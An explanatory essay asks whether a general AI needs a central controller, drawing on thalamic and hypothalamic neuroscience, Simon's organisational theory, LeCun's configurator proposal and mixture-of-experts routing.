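# Does a general intelligence need a central controller? Brains, societies and the design of AGI

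## What central control means in a brain, a society and a machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Its builders must decide how its parts will work together. They can put one part in charge, which receives the other parts' findings and overrules them when necessary, or they can let many parts work side by side and settle matters through exchange, competition or shared rules. Both arrangements seem to have working examples. Many accounts of the brain describe a few structures that regulate the rest from the top down. Human societies coordinate far more loosely, yet they feed cities and run sciences that no single person understands.

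A central controller gives engineers one place to set the system's goals, inspect its plans and stop it. It can also become a bottleneck, and its errors spread to everything that depends on it. A system without one may keep running when a component breaks, but its components can work against each other, and engineers may not find any single place to change the system's overall goal.

### Controllers and hierarchies

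A central controller is a single part of a system that receives information from the other parts and whose decisions override theirs. A weather bureau is not a central controller, because it gathers reports from everywhere but has no power to give orders. A fire alarm is not one either, because it responds only to smoke, even though it can empty a building.

Top-down control is a weaker notion. It is the influence of a goal, rule or higher-level process on lower-level processing. Someone looking for a red mug notices red things sooner because the goal has changed how the visual system processes its input. Such influence can come from several places at once. *Neural dynamics of cognitive control* (Zhou, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) uses "controller" for any brain region that sends top-down signals, so a brain can have a dozen controllers without having a central one.

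"Hierarchy" is more ambiguous, because it has at least three senses that bear on the design of a mind: command, supervision and nesting. In a hierarchy of command, each part takes orders from a boss, who takes orders from a higher boss. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, treated this as a special case of a system whose parts themselves consist of parts, down to some lowest level. This wider sense, nesting, does not require one part to command another. Organs consist of tissues and tissues consist of cells, just as paragraphs consist of sentences.

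Nesting has advantages of its own, which Simon illustrated with two watchmakers. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts and has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he puts it down, so he finishes only 44 attempts in a million (0.99 to the power of 1,000). Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes nine out of ten attempts. He loses about five parts' work when he is interrupted, while Tempus loses about a hundred. Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. Hora's whole advantage comes from the stable intermediate units, not from a part that commands the others. Joe Mahoney, in a comment on the blog post *Simon on Hierarchy* (2006), pointed out that Simon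 left open whether markets or authority coordinate the parts.

Supervision lies between the two. *Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) describes behaviour in terms of schemas, which are stored programs for familiar actions. A schema takes control of behaviour once its activation passes a threshold. Conflicting schemas compete, in a process the paper calls contention scheduling. A supervisory system can bias this competition towards one schema or another when an action is new, poorly learned or dangerous, or when the person has to plan. It can override a habit this way, but it does not select individual actions itself.

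Neuroscientists use "hierarchy" in other ways too. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, distinguished at least four, and they listed control or dominance only as a further possibility. The field's most famous hierarchy, a wiring diagram of the monkey's visual areas, sorts those areas by the tissue layers in which their connections start and end. Hundreds of thousands of arrangements satisfy the sorting rule equally well, so a high position in the diagram is poor evidence of authority. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, give the example of V4, a visual area that ranks midway by what it represents and at or near the top by how well connected it is. They write that the second ranking may add detail to the first, conflict with it, or be a separate kind of order. They add that researchers who choose the last option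 should stop talking as if the brain had one hierarchy.

A society-like organisation has many semi-independent parts that coordinate through exchange, competition or shared rules, and no part commands all the others. Its parts can still be nested. Simon noted that families form villages and villages form larger groupings, and this nesting does not require a single leader over the whole.

### Four jobs of control

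In *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, the neuroscientist David Badre defines cognitive control as the mechanisms that organise thought or action to achieve a goal, particularly when the behaviour is not habitual. He adds that most researchers consider it a collection of functions rather than a single one. Four jobs are enough for comparing brains with firms and machines: setting goals, routing information to the parts that need it, choosing between conflicting actions, and checking results. A system may centralise some of these and distribute the others.

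When a person makes tea, the goal looks central because one intention covers everything that follows, although thirst, the time of day or a guest may have prompted it. *Effects of proactive control and reward incentives* (Dodds, Falcon-Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) describes the task as an overarching goal with a sequence of steps under it: fill the kettle, switch it on, pour, add milk. Practice links the steps until each sets off the next, which is why people sometimes switch the kettle on again after they have poured the water, or put milk in the coffee of a friend who asked for it black.

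Routing is less centralized than the goal. The sight of the water level has to affect the hand that holds the kettle, but the voice on the radio does not. In Norman and Shallice's model, current perceptions go into a common store rather than to a particular schema, and each schema responds when the store's contents match its own trigger conditions. Schemas also compete to be selected, a process called contention scheduling. *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior* gives the example of "add sugar" and "add milk" competing for the hand once the water is in the cup.

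Checking means noticing errors, such as switching on an empty kettle, which *The tool in the brain* gives as a typical error of sequence. Another person and a machine can do part of the checking. In *The efficacy of a task model approach to ADL rehabilitation in stroke*, a randomised trial of training in everyday activities, stroke patients made tea in front of a screen while a clinician followed them by video and logged each action. When a patient made an error, the system displayed a cue.

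Botvinick and Plaut (2002), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, showed that the brain need not contain a hierarchy of controllers just because a task like tea-making can be described as a goal with steps below it. They trained a recurrent neural network, one whose internal state feeds back into its next step, to make coffee. It learned the task even though no unit in it stood for "make coffee" or "add sugar", and when they slightly degraded its internal state, it made slips like those of distracted people. They also described a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one scoop and two scoops respectively. A single "add sugar" unit could not vary the amount, while separate units for each customer would not capture what the three versions of the task have in common.

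Cooper and Shallice, in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, answered with their own simulations and defended explicit goals and hierarchy. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique had mistaken details of implementation for matters of theory. More recent evidence gives the hierarchical side some support. *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements* compared two models of how people reach for a series of targets. The models differed only in whether they planned hierarchically, and the flat one could not account for many of the observed movements. But a plan can contain sub-plans without requiring a central controller.

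Now suppose the person goes to a café. The owner sets the menu and the goal, which is to sell tea at a profit. Orders go from the till to the kettle without involving the owner. When two staff want the same kettle, they usually settle it between themselves, and call the shift manager if they can't. Customers do much of the checking by sending back bad tea, and the owner counts the takings at night. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) presents Simon's view of a firm in similar terms, with a staff that does the work and a supervisory staff that influences it through training, loyalty and authority. Even this description is simplified, since Simon himself wrote that formal hierarchy in human organisations "exists only on paper", because people deal with one another in many ways besides the lines of authority.

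The buyers and sellers in the market that supplies the café have goals, but the market itself has none. Much of the routing happens through prices. When a drought in a tea-growing region raises the price, a blender on another continent buys less, even without hearing about the drought. If two buyers want the same lot, the higher bidder gets it. Checking may be partly centralised even in a market, since buyers taste the tea themselves but food inspectors and courts have powers over everyone who trades.

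### The parts of a brain

Arguments about central control repeatedly refer to a few brain structures. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, on which perception, language and planning depend. Its front part, the prefrontal cortex, keeps goals and rules active while a person works towards something. The thalamus, a paired structure deep in the brain, exchanges signals with almost all of the cortex. The hypothalamus, below the thalamus, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The amygdala, a cluster of cells in each temporal lobe, helps give events, especially threats, their emotional significance. The amygdala and the hippocampus, which supports memory, belong to what older textbooks call the limbic system, though the name is disputed. The basal ganglia are a group of deep structures that hold back most possible actions and release a few. The brainstem connects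 the brain to the spinal cord and sustains breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness.

These parts work in loops, so it is hard to say which of them decides. In Badre's account of how the brain releases a movement, cells in the cortex represent several candidate actions, all too weak to proceed because one part of the basal ganglia suppresses the thalamus. The cortex also sends signals about these candidates to another part of the basal ganglia, the striatum, which receives input from wide areas of the cortex and has learned, with the help of dopamine, which actions worked well in which situations. If an action has worked well in situations like the present one, "Go" cells in the striatum set off a chain of signals that lifts the suppression. The thalamus then passes the result on, and the action goes ahead. Some theorists think the same loops also control which goals enter working memory.

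### Three tests of a central controller

Three questions help distinguish a central controller from a part that is merely busy or important. Does information from the other parts converge on it? Do its decisions override theirs? Does the whole fail without it? These questions are worth asking separately for each job.

Information can converge on one part of a system without making that part a central controller. At a tea sale, all the bids go to the auctioneer, but the auctioneer has to accept the highest, and if the auctioneer falls ill the traders can find another or deal privately. In the brain, the best evidence of convergence concerns the frontoparietal network, a set of areas towards the front and the upper back of the cortex. Badre describes an experiment in which people performed 64 small tasks in a scanner. This network changed its connections with other networks more than any other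 did, and spread them most evenly, as a hub would. But a hub need not control what passes through it, as a telephone exchange shows, and a later analysis split this network into at least two with different patterns of connection.

An explicit goal biases the brain's choice of action but does not always override a habit. Dodds and colleagues had 40 people learn a repeating sequence of six key presses and told them to hold back whenever a red square appeared. On average, they still pressed the habitual key on 19.6 per cent of those occasions. A warning at the start of the trial markedly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Fast stopping looks more like a veto. It depends on the subthalamic nucleus, a small part of the basal ganglia that can interrupt the slower process of selecting an action, though only for the narrow purpose of stopping. In a study of mice that Badre cites, stimulating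 certain cells there made the animals stop licking, and after the researchers inhibited the nucleus, a surprising stimulus no longer stopped them.

The failure test is the easiest to misread. Severe damage to the brainstem can stop breathing, and a computer shuts down without its power supply, but neither part plans anything. Partial failures are more informative. For example, damage to particular frontal areas impairs the ability to stop an action. Badre reports that this deficit is separable from the effects of damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, which suggests that different parts do different jobs.

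The same tests apply to software. An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes or stops. A multi-agent system has several agents that work on a task and exchange messages or shared files. Often one of them is an orchestrator, which divides up the task and collects or checks the others' work. An orchestrator may be less central than it would look on an organisation chart, because the user may have set the goal and, if the agents read each other's files directly, much of the information never reaches the orchestrator.

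### The main positions

Supporters of central control hold that a general intelligence needs a part that regulates all the others, and they point to the thalamus or the prefrontal cortex as examples. *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control* uses the phrase "apex controllers" for the role that some theories give to the frontmost prefrontal areas. A narrower position would centralise only the goals, much as the hypothalamus and limbic circuits set an animal's needs, and leave the means to other parts. Opponents reply that the brain has no central controller and that control emerges from many local interactions. Some add the homunculus problem, which is that a controller intelligent enough to run a mind would itself need explaining. Others would build a single mind as a society of simple processes, an idea best known from Marvin Minsky's "society of mind". Advocates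 of patchwork AGI expect general capability to arise from many agents working together, none of them generally intelligent on its own. Many designers of multi-agent systems want a compromise in which agents work independently and an orchestrator assigns and checks their work.

Two cautions apply to the evidence on all sides. Badre observes that researchers often treat a single controller in the brain as the null hypothesis, so a sloppy experiment that finds no difference between two kinds of control seems to confirm it. He asks defenders of the idea for positive predictions. Zhou and colleagues warn about the metaphor of a chief executive who sets objectives, delegates and reviews performance, which psychologists have long used to describe control. A theory that began as a description of a company is weak evidence that minds need a central controller.

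## The case for central control: how the thalamus regulates the cortex

Supporters of central control draw evidence from the thalamus, which researchers can silence or excite for a fraction of a second while an animal works on a task. The cortex contains many specialised circuits, and different tasks need different combinations of them. Reading aloud, for example, combines vision with speech, while catching a ball combines vision with arm movement. The wiring between these circuits changes slowly, but people can switch tasks in a second or so, so some mechanism has to temporarily strengthen certain connections and weaken others. The thalamus is a natural candidate because its connections reach so widely. On this view, the brain is general because a hub determines which cortical circuits work together.

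Anticevic and Halassa (2023) defend a version of this view in *The thalamus in psychosis spectrum disorder*. They describe the thalamus as a bottleneck for information passing between association areas, the parts of the cortex that combine information instead of handling a single sense. Several frontal areas have specialized roles, such as estimating value or updating the rules of a task, and the thalamus lets them interact in different ways depending on the situation.

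### From relay to regulator

Early accounts treated the thalamus as a relay that passes signals on without changing them much. According to *The Cognitive Thalamus as a Gateway to Mental Representations*, almost all definitions of what the thalamus does include this idea. It came from research on vision. As Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Contribution of Thalamic Nuclei in Salience Processing*, the early studies looked at the lateral geniculate nucleus, a cluster of thalamic cells that receives an orderly map of the retina and sends an equally orderly map to the visual cortex. A geniculate cell adds little to the signal it receives. As few as three retinal cells can drive it, according to Anticevic and Halassa, and it responds to much the same spots of light as they do.

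But the thalamus has more than fifty nuclei, and this description fits only some of them. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* (Koster and Mo, 2026) distinguishes first-order nuclei, which pass on signals from the senses, from higher-order nuclei, which receive much of their input from the cortex and project back to it. A mere relay from cortex to cortex would be redundant, because cortical areas already connect directly with each other. The direct route and the route through the thalamus also start from largely separate groups of cells, which suggests that they carry different information. In mice, for instance, one visual area receives more information about arousal and movement through the thalamus than directly from other visual areas.

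The change of view also depended on distinguishing two kinds of input. A driving input makes a cell fire and largely determines what the cell responds to. A modulating input changes how strongly the cell responds to its driving inputs. This strength of amplification is called gain, and like the volume on a radio, it can change without altering the information being carried. Gating is the extreme case, in which the gain falls so low that nothing gets through.

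Some of the most direct evidence that the thalamus coordinates separate areas comes from the pulvinar, a higher-order nucleus connected to many visual areas. Anticevic and Halassa describe recordings from monkeys in which the pulvinar coordinated the rhythms of early and late visual areas during attention tasks. Inactivating the pulvinar disrupted this coordination. Researchers know more about the mechanism in another higher-order nucleus, the mediodorsal thalamus, which has heavy two-way connections with the prefrontal cortex.

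### The loop between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex

Schmitt, Wimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Thalamic amplification of cortical connectivity sustains attentional control*, gave mice a task in which they had to keep a rule in mind. The mouse put its snout into a port and heard filtered noise for a tenth of a second. Low-pass noise, which keeps the lower frequencies, meant it should follow a light, and high-pass noise meant it should follow a sound. The mouse then held its head still through a silent delay of about 0.4 seconds, with no reminder of the rule. After the delay, a light and a sound directed it to opposite sides, and it got a reward only if it followed the one the rule specified.

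The loop begins in the prefrontal cortex. Schmitt and colleagues recorded more than 3,200 cells there, and 512 of them carried information about the rule. Each fired for only a moment, at its own point in the delay, and most signalled only one of the two rules. Cells that signalled the same rule at overlapping times seemed to have stronger connections with each other. This suggests that a rule survives the delay as a chain of activity, in which each group of cells activates the next. When the researchers disturbed the early part of the chain, the later part weakened, even if they left the cue alone.

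The prefrontal cells excite the mediodorsal thalamus. In the lateral part of this nucleus, 58 per cent of the recorded cells had peaks of firing that depended on prefrontal activity, and suppressing the prefrontal cortex eliminated even the earliest peaks. But the vast majority of thalamic cells behaved the same under both rules, and the researchers failed to identify the rule from the activity of 156 of them using a statistical decoder.

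The thalamus then strengthens the connections between cells in the prefrontal cortex. It raises the firing of inhibitory cells and also the influence that excitatory cells have on each other, so the excitatory cells fire at about the same overall rate as before. To test this, Schmitt and colleagues stimulated the thalamus and a pathway within the prefrontal cortex, first separately and then together. The combined response was larger than the sum of the two separate responses, as expected if one input multiplies the effect of the other. In the same test on the visual relay and the visual cortex, the combined response was smaller than the sum. The stronger connections in the prefrontal cortex let activity reach the next cells in the chain, which excite the thalamus in turn, and the cycle continues until the mouse makes its choice.

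To find out whether the mice needed this loop, the researchers used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to light. When they silenced the mediodorsal thalamus during the delay, the mice could no longer apply the rule, although its first traces still appeared in the prefrontal cortex. A second version of the task had four possible answers, so that each response showed both which sense a mouse was following and on which side it had perceived the target. Mice tended to follow the wrong sense when the mediodorsal thalamus was silenced, whereas silencing the visual relay made them misjudge the side while still following the right sense.

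When Schmitt and colleagues made the mediodorsal thalamus more excitable, the prefrontal cortex held more information about the rule, and prefrontal cells that had not signalled a rule before began to do so. The rate of lapses fell by 26 per cent, and individual mice performed better than the laboratory's animals typically did. When the researchers excited the prefrontal cortex instead, its cells fired at the wrong moments, information about the rule declined and performance dropped substantially. The behavioural comparison used only four mice, with 16 sessions for each manipulation, but the two effects went in opposite directions.

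Other laboratories have found a similar dependence. In one experiment that Koster and Mo review, mice had to remember which arm of a maze they had visited and, after a delay, choose the other. Suppressing the connection from the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex impaired their performance only when done during the delay. Suppressing the reverse connection impaired it when done either during the delay or at the moment of choice.

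### How gain can keep a rule

A small model shows why a part of the brain can be essential to a rule without representing it. Suppose that one chain of prefrontal cells stands for "follow the light" and another for "follow the sound". At each step, a group of cells passes on 0.8 of its activity to the next group, and the thalamus multiplies this by a gain *g*. If *x* is the activity of a chain at step *t*, then

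*x*(*t* + 1) = 0.8 × *g* × *x*(*t*)

and after *n* steps the activity is (0.8*g*)ⁿ times what it was at the start. Let the cue set the light chain to 1 and leave the sound chain at 0. With a gain of 1, activity in the light chain falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and then 0.33, so after five steps only a third of it is left. With a gain of 1.25, the product of 0.8 and 1.25 is exactly 1, and the activity persists.

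The gain is the same whichever rule applies, so someone who could observe only the thalamus would see that it was helping to maintain something, but could not tell what. If the cue never starts a chain, the gain of 1.25 has no effect because it is multiplying zero.

The model also gives a simple reason why exciting the prefrontal cortex might do harm. General excitation adds activity to both chains, regardless of which one the cue has started. Suppose it adds 0.2 to each at every step, while the gain stays at 1:

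| Condition | Light chain after five steps | Sound chain after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, no help | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gain 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gain 1, with 0.2 added to both chains | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The extra excitation keeps the light chain fully active, but the sound chain is now two-thirds as active, so a mouse might easily follow the wrong one. Schmitt and colleagues found a similar problem in a far more detailed simulation with spiking neurons, where exciting the prefrontal cells caused cross-talk between the chains.

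The small model has two weaknesses that matter for design. First, it needs almost exactly the right gain. Over 50 steps, activity shrinks to 0.13 with a gain of 1.2 and grows about sevenfold with a gain of 1.3. Second, it preserves mistakes. If noise puts 0.3 into the sound chain at the start, a gain of 1.25 maintains that error for as long as it maintains the correct rule. A useful regulator therefore also has to be able to reduce activity, and it needs some information about when to do so.

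### Amplifying some signals and suppressing others

The mediodorsal thalamus seems to have separate circuits for amplifying and suppressing prefrontal activity. In *Thalamic circuits for independent control of prefrontal signal and noise*, Mukherjee, Lam and colleagues (2021) identified two groups of its cells, which carry different receptors and overlap by only about 5 to 15 per cent. Cells with the D2 dopamine receptor mostly connect to prefrontal cells that inhibit other inhibitory cells. This reduces inhibition and amplifies prefrontal connections. Cells with a receptor called GRIK4 mostly connect to inhibitory cells that suppress prefrontal activity directly.

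To see when each group mattered, the researchers replaced the single cue with a series of sixteen short pulses. Some pulses meant "follow the light", some meant "follow the sound" and some were blank, and the mouse had to follow whichever instruction came more often. When the pulses conflicted, silencing the suppressing cells made the mice worse, but silencing the amplifying cells made them better on the hardest trials. When the pulses agreed but only one to five of the sixteen carried any information, silencing the amplifying cells made the mice worse and silencing the suppressing cells made them better.

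More gain helps when there is too little evidence but hurts when the evidence conflicts. A regulator that adjusted gain the same way in both situations would be wrong in one of them. The thalamus appears to track the difference, because some of its cells fired more on trials with high conflict and others on trials with low conflict. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that this conflict signal weakened when they cut off input from the prefrontal cortex.

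The thalamus may also help the cortex to change rules. When an animal makes a mistake, it may have misread the cue, or the rule may have changed without warning. *Prefrontal transthalamic uncertainty processing drives flexible switching* (a 2025 study of tree shrews) compared these two causes. Prefrontal cells mixed the two kinds of uncertainty with other features of the task, whereas the mediodorsal thalamus represented them independently. After the rule reversed, the relevant thalamic cells drove the prefrontal cortex to reconfigure itself. The error signal came from the cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of each hemisphere that monitors mistakes. According to Koster and Mo, inhibiting the path from the cingulate cortex to the thalamus delayed the switch, while inhibiting the direct path to the prefrontal cortex had no effect. This is good evidence that the thalamic route matters,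 because the direct path could not replace it.

### Evidence from people

Researchers cannot silence a healthy person's thalamus, so the human evidence comes from strokes and brain scans. Stockert, Hormig-Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamic disconnection from prefrontal cognitive control networks contributes to thalamic aphasia*, studied 101 people who had had a first stroke in the thalamus. Seventeen had language problems, most often trouble finding words and a lack of spontaneous speech, and all seventeen had damage on the left. These problems were associated with damage to fibres between the mediodorsal thalamus and the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. The researchers found no evidence of a direct disconnection between the thalamus and the classic language areas. These findings fit the idea that the thalamus helps to control language rather than to store words or grammar. But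 most patients with left-sided damage had no language problem, and the researchers used the wiring of 25 healthy people to estimate which connections were broken.

If the thalamus helps with control, its connection to control areas should matter less once a task has become automatic. Jarrett, Zwosta and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Changes Between Thalamic Nuclei and Cortical Networks Across Stimulus–Response Learning*, scanned 52 people while they learned by trial and error which key to press for each of eight pictures. Over 784 trials, the activity of the higher-order thalamus became less closely linked to that of the frontoparietal network, the main candidate for a hub in the cortex. But other links grew stronger, including those between the pulvinar and a different control network, so the thalamus stayed involved as the behaviour became automatic.

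Scans also support the distinction between a relay and a regulator. In *Broadscale dampening of uncertainty adjustment in the aging brain*, thalamic activity tracked how people adjusted to an uncertain task, most strongly in the mediodorsal nucleus and other regions that project to frontal and parietal areas. The visual relay did not respond to the uncertainty. Anatomy alone provides much weaker evidence. *Thalamic subregional signatures of cognitive dysfunction in type 2 diabetes mellitus* reports that part of the left mediodorsal nucleus was smaller in people with diabetes, but no link between the scans and cognitive performance remained significant after statistical correction.

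### Routing without commanding

The obvious objection is that the cortex directs the thalamus. In the mouse experiments, the rule first appeared in the prefrontal cortex, and the thalamic activity depended on it. Schmitt and colleagues also found that when a mouse applied the wrong rule, its thalamic cells fired just as they did on correct trials. The prefrontal cortex was representing the wrong rule, and the thalamus supported it just as it would have supported the right one, whereas a central controller should be able to correct that kind of mistake.

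Defenders can reply that every controller gets its information from somewhere, and that the thalamus does more than send the cortex's messages back. In one experiment that Anticevic and Halassa describe, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Cells in the parietal cortex responded to the direction, while cells in the pulvinar responded to how consistent the motion was, whatever its direction. A regulator can use a signal like this to adjust how much the rest of the brain relies on the evidence, even without information about the direction itself.

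The tests from the previous section help to settle how much control this is. Information from frontal, sensory and motor areas converges on the mediodorsal thalamus, and single cells in it project to several parts of the prefrontal cortex. But this convergence does not show that it connects those areas to each other. Koster and Mo caution that most of its known connections run back and forth between it and the same cortical area, and that direct evidence of a route through it from one area to another is limited. They add that nobody has yet isolated a complete route of this kind through any thalamic nucleus in a behaving animal.

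The thalamus only partly meets the test of being able to override the cortex. It can determine whether a rule is maintained and how quickly the cortex commits to a choice, and it can help the cortex abandon a rule that no longer works. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the thalamus can replace the cortex's rule with one of its own.

The results of the failure test are mixed. Briefly silencing the mediodorsal thalamus is harmful, but permanent damage can have surprisingly little effect. Mair, Francoeur and Gibson (2021), in *Central Thalamic-Medial Prefrontal Control of Adaptive Responding in the Rat*, conclude that lesions there have limited effects on several memory tasks that depend on the prefrontal cortex. Lesions of some neighbouring thalamic nuclei have effects more like those of prefrontal damage. Mediodorsal lesions may have limited effects because the cortex adapts, since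 lesions made before training were associated with a change in what prefrontal cells responded to.

Damage early in life complicates the case further. Ouhaz, Iben-Daoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental disruption of the mediodorsal thalamus alters prefrontal dopamine D2 receptor expression*, destroyed much of the mediodorsal thalamus in four-day-old rats. As adults, these rats lacked latent inhibition, the normal tendency to learn less about a stimulus that has repeatedly proved unimportant. They also had more D2 dopamine receptors in the prefrontal cortex. Haloperidol, which blocks those receptors, restored normal behaviour although the thalamus was still damaged. Each group had only five rats, but the result suggests that abnormal development of the cortex, rather than the absence of a controller, caused some of the trouble.

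Failures in brain regions other than the thalamus matter too. Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, gave macaques a choice between two options, one of which usually gave a reward until the two swapped. They used ultrasound to disrupt the thalamus, the dorsomedial frontal cortex or the hippocampus. Each disruption impaired performance in a different way, and the animals no longer relied on an estimate of whether the options had swapped. This fits a distributed view of executive functions at least as well as it fits a single hub.

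The thalamus has a stronger claim to routing than to the other three jobs of control, because it adjusts how strongly circuits influence each other. It contributes to checking by helping to distinguish a misread cue from a changed rule, but the error signal starts in the cortex. It also takes part in choosing between actions, through its loops with the basal ganglia and the frontal lobe. Goals come from elsewhere, including the limbic and hypothalamic circuits.

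### From the thalamus to an AGI

If this account is right, an AGI could have many specialised parts and a much smaller regulator that changes how they work together. In *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, Kurshan (2023) argues in general terms for designing such coordination deliberately, because separate abilities such as perception, planning and language do not automatically form a coherent system, and because it is risky to leave something as important as alignment with human goals to chance. The proposal does not require a single controller or a copy of the brain. It would let a system learn its own architecture within goals that the designers set, and would allow different architectures for different uses.

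In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a more specific proposal in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His design has separate modules for perception, for predicting the world, for rating how bad an outcome would be (the cost module), for choosing actions and for short-term memory. A sixth module, the configurator, takes input from all the others and adjusts them for the task at hand. For example, it could focus perception on a cup's handle and set the cost module to reward progress towards picking up the cup. Basic drives would stay hard-wired, but the configurator could change how much each one counted.

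LeCun's configurator is much closer to a central controller than the mediodorsal thalamus is. It has to determine what a task requires and break it into smaller goals, while the thalamus in the mouse experiments did not even represent the rule. LeCun left open how a configurator would learn to do this. The best-known systems that followed developed other parts of the design, especially perception and prediction. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from video to predict what would happen next, and a version of it planned the movements of robot arms. A person still did the hardest part of the configurator's work by giving the system its goal as a picture.

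Many large language models already contain a simpler kind of regulator. A mixture-of-experts model has layers with several subnetworks, called experts, and a small learned router that selects a few of them for each token, or piece of text. Suppose a router gives four experts the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the best two. A standard formula turns the scores 2 and 1 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The layer then multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds the results, skipping the other two experts. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only some of them for each token, which saves computation.

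The weights act rather like gain, and the router does route information, but it does none of the other three jobs. It does not set the model's goals, which come from training and the user's instructions. It does not resolve conflicts between the selected experts, because the layer blends their outputs in proportions set before the experts run. It cannot check those outputs either, since it picks the experts before they have produced any. Nor is it central, because each of these layers normally has its own router. A regulator closer to the mediodorsal thalamus would need to receive signals about conflict and error from the other parts, and to hold a configuration steady over many steps until those signals warrant a change.

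## The case for central goals: how limbic and hypothalamic circuits steer behaviour

The thalamus helped the mice keep a rule in mind, but something else made the reward worth working for. Those who would centralise only a mind's goals point to a few circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that determine what counts as good or bad for the animal. The rest of the brain learns how to get what is good and avoid what is bad. An AGI built this way would have a small component that sets goals and a large one that learns how to achieve them.

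### From bodily states to drives

A source of goals has to turn the state of the body into a reason to act. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a theory of how this could work. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, and in its standard form the designer decides what counts as a reward. In their theory the reward comes from the body. Each internal variable *h*, such as temperature or energy, has a set point *h*\*, which is its best level. The drive is the distance between the current state and the set points. In the simplest version this is ordinary geometric distance:

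drive = √((*h*₁\* − *h*₁)² + (*h*₂\* − *h*₂)² + …)

The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive. Suppose an animal's energy should be 10 but is 4. A meal worth 5 raises it to 9, so the drive falls from 6 to 1 and the reward is 5. If the animal eats the same meal when its energy is already 10, the drive rises from 0 to 5 and the reward is −5. Needs also interfere with each other. An animal that is short of 3 units of energy and 4 of water has a drive of 5. A meal that makes up the energy leaves a drive of 4, so the reward is only 1, whereas it would have been 3 if the animal had not been thirsty.

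If an agent maximises these rewards over time and gives later ones somewhat less weight, it also minimises its long-run deviations from the set points. It can learn behaviour that nobody specified in its drive. In a simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, an animal heard a bell before each spell of cold and learned to shiver at the bell, before its temperature had fallen.

### How the brain spreads value and alertness

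One well-studied source of hunger is a group of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, after a protein they produce. They become active when the body is short of energy. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, studied how AgRP neurons affect dopamine, a chemical that helps to make things rewarding and to drive learning. In adult mice, these neurons have no direct connections to the relevant dopamine cells, which are in the midbrain.

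When the researchers activated the AgRP neurons, the average level of dopamine did not rise, but the dopamine cells received inhibitory signals about half as often. Dopamine then rose much more when the mice encountered food, while the response to cocaine fell. The effect ran mainly through another part of the hypothalamus, where the AgRP neurons suppress cells that would otherwise limit the dopamine response. Switching off the dopamine cells for the first five minutes after food arrived made the mice eat less over the next half hour, but doing so from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference. These results help to explain why hunger is unpleasant and yet makes eating more rewarding. The effect resembles the gain that the thalamus applies to cortical circuits, except that it favours one kind of goal.

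Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how large groups of cells respond instead of carrying a detailed message from one cell to the next. Noradrenaline, which affects alertness, is another. The physicist Claudius Gros distinguishes fast brain processes, such as the firing of cells during reasoning, from slow ones that set the brain's operating mode. In *Emotional control*, Gros (2011) assigns the slow processes to neuromodulators. These chemicals can move an animal from a focused state, in which it exploits what it has already learned, to a curious and easily distracted one.

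The cortex also influences these broadcasts. The brain's main source of noradrenaline is the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. In *Top-down control of sustained attention by the medial prefrontal cortex*, Rehg, Olivares and colleagues (2025) activated the prefrontal cells that project to it while mice did a task in which they had to touch a screen for one image and ignore another. False alarms fell from 12 to 8 per cent, and the mice responded to the correct image about as often as before. But when the researchers made the images harder to see, activating these cells had no effect, and inhibiting them reduced false alarms. The right amount of this signal seemed to depend on the task.

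### Influence in both directions

The amygdala attaches value to particular events. *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (LeDoux, 2000) reviews experiments in which a rat hears a tone just before a mild electric shock. After a few pairings, sometimes only one, the tone alone makes the rat freeze. Information about the tone reaches the amygdala by two routes, one directly from the thalamus and one through the auditory cortex, and either route is enough for a simple tone. The amygdala acts on brainstem circuits that control freezing, heart rate and stress hormones.

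If the tone keeps sounding without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, partly because the prefrontal cortex dampens the amygdala's response. Linley and Viena (2026), in *Prefrontal-midline thalamic circuitry in rodents*, describe one route for such influence, through a nucleus in the middle of the thalamus. They call the prefrontal cortex the brain's central executive, but they also describe a neighbouring nucleus that carries emotional information from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex.

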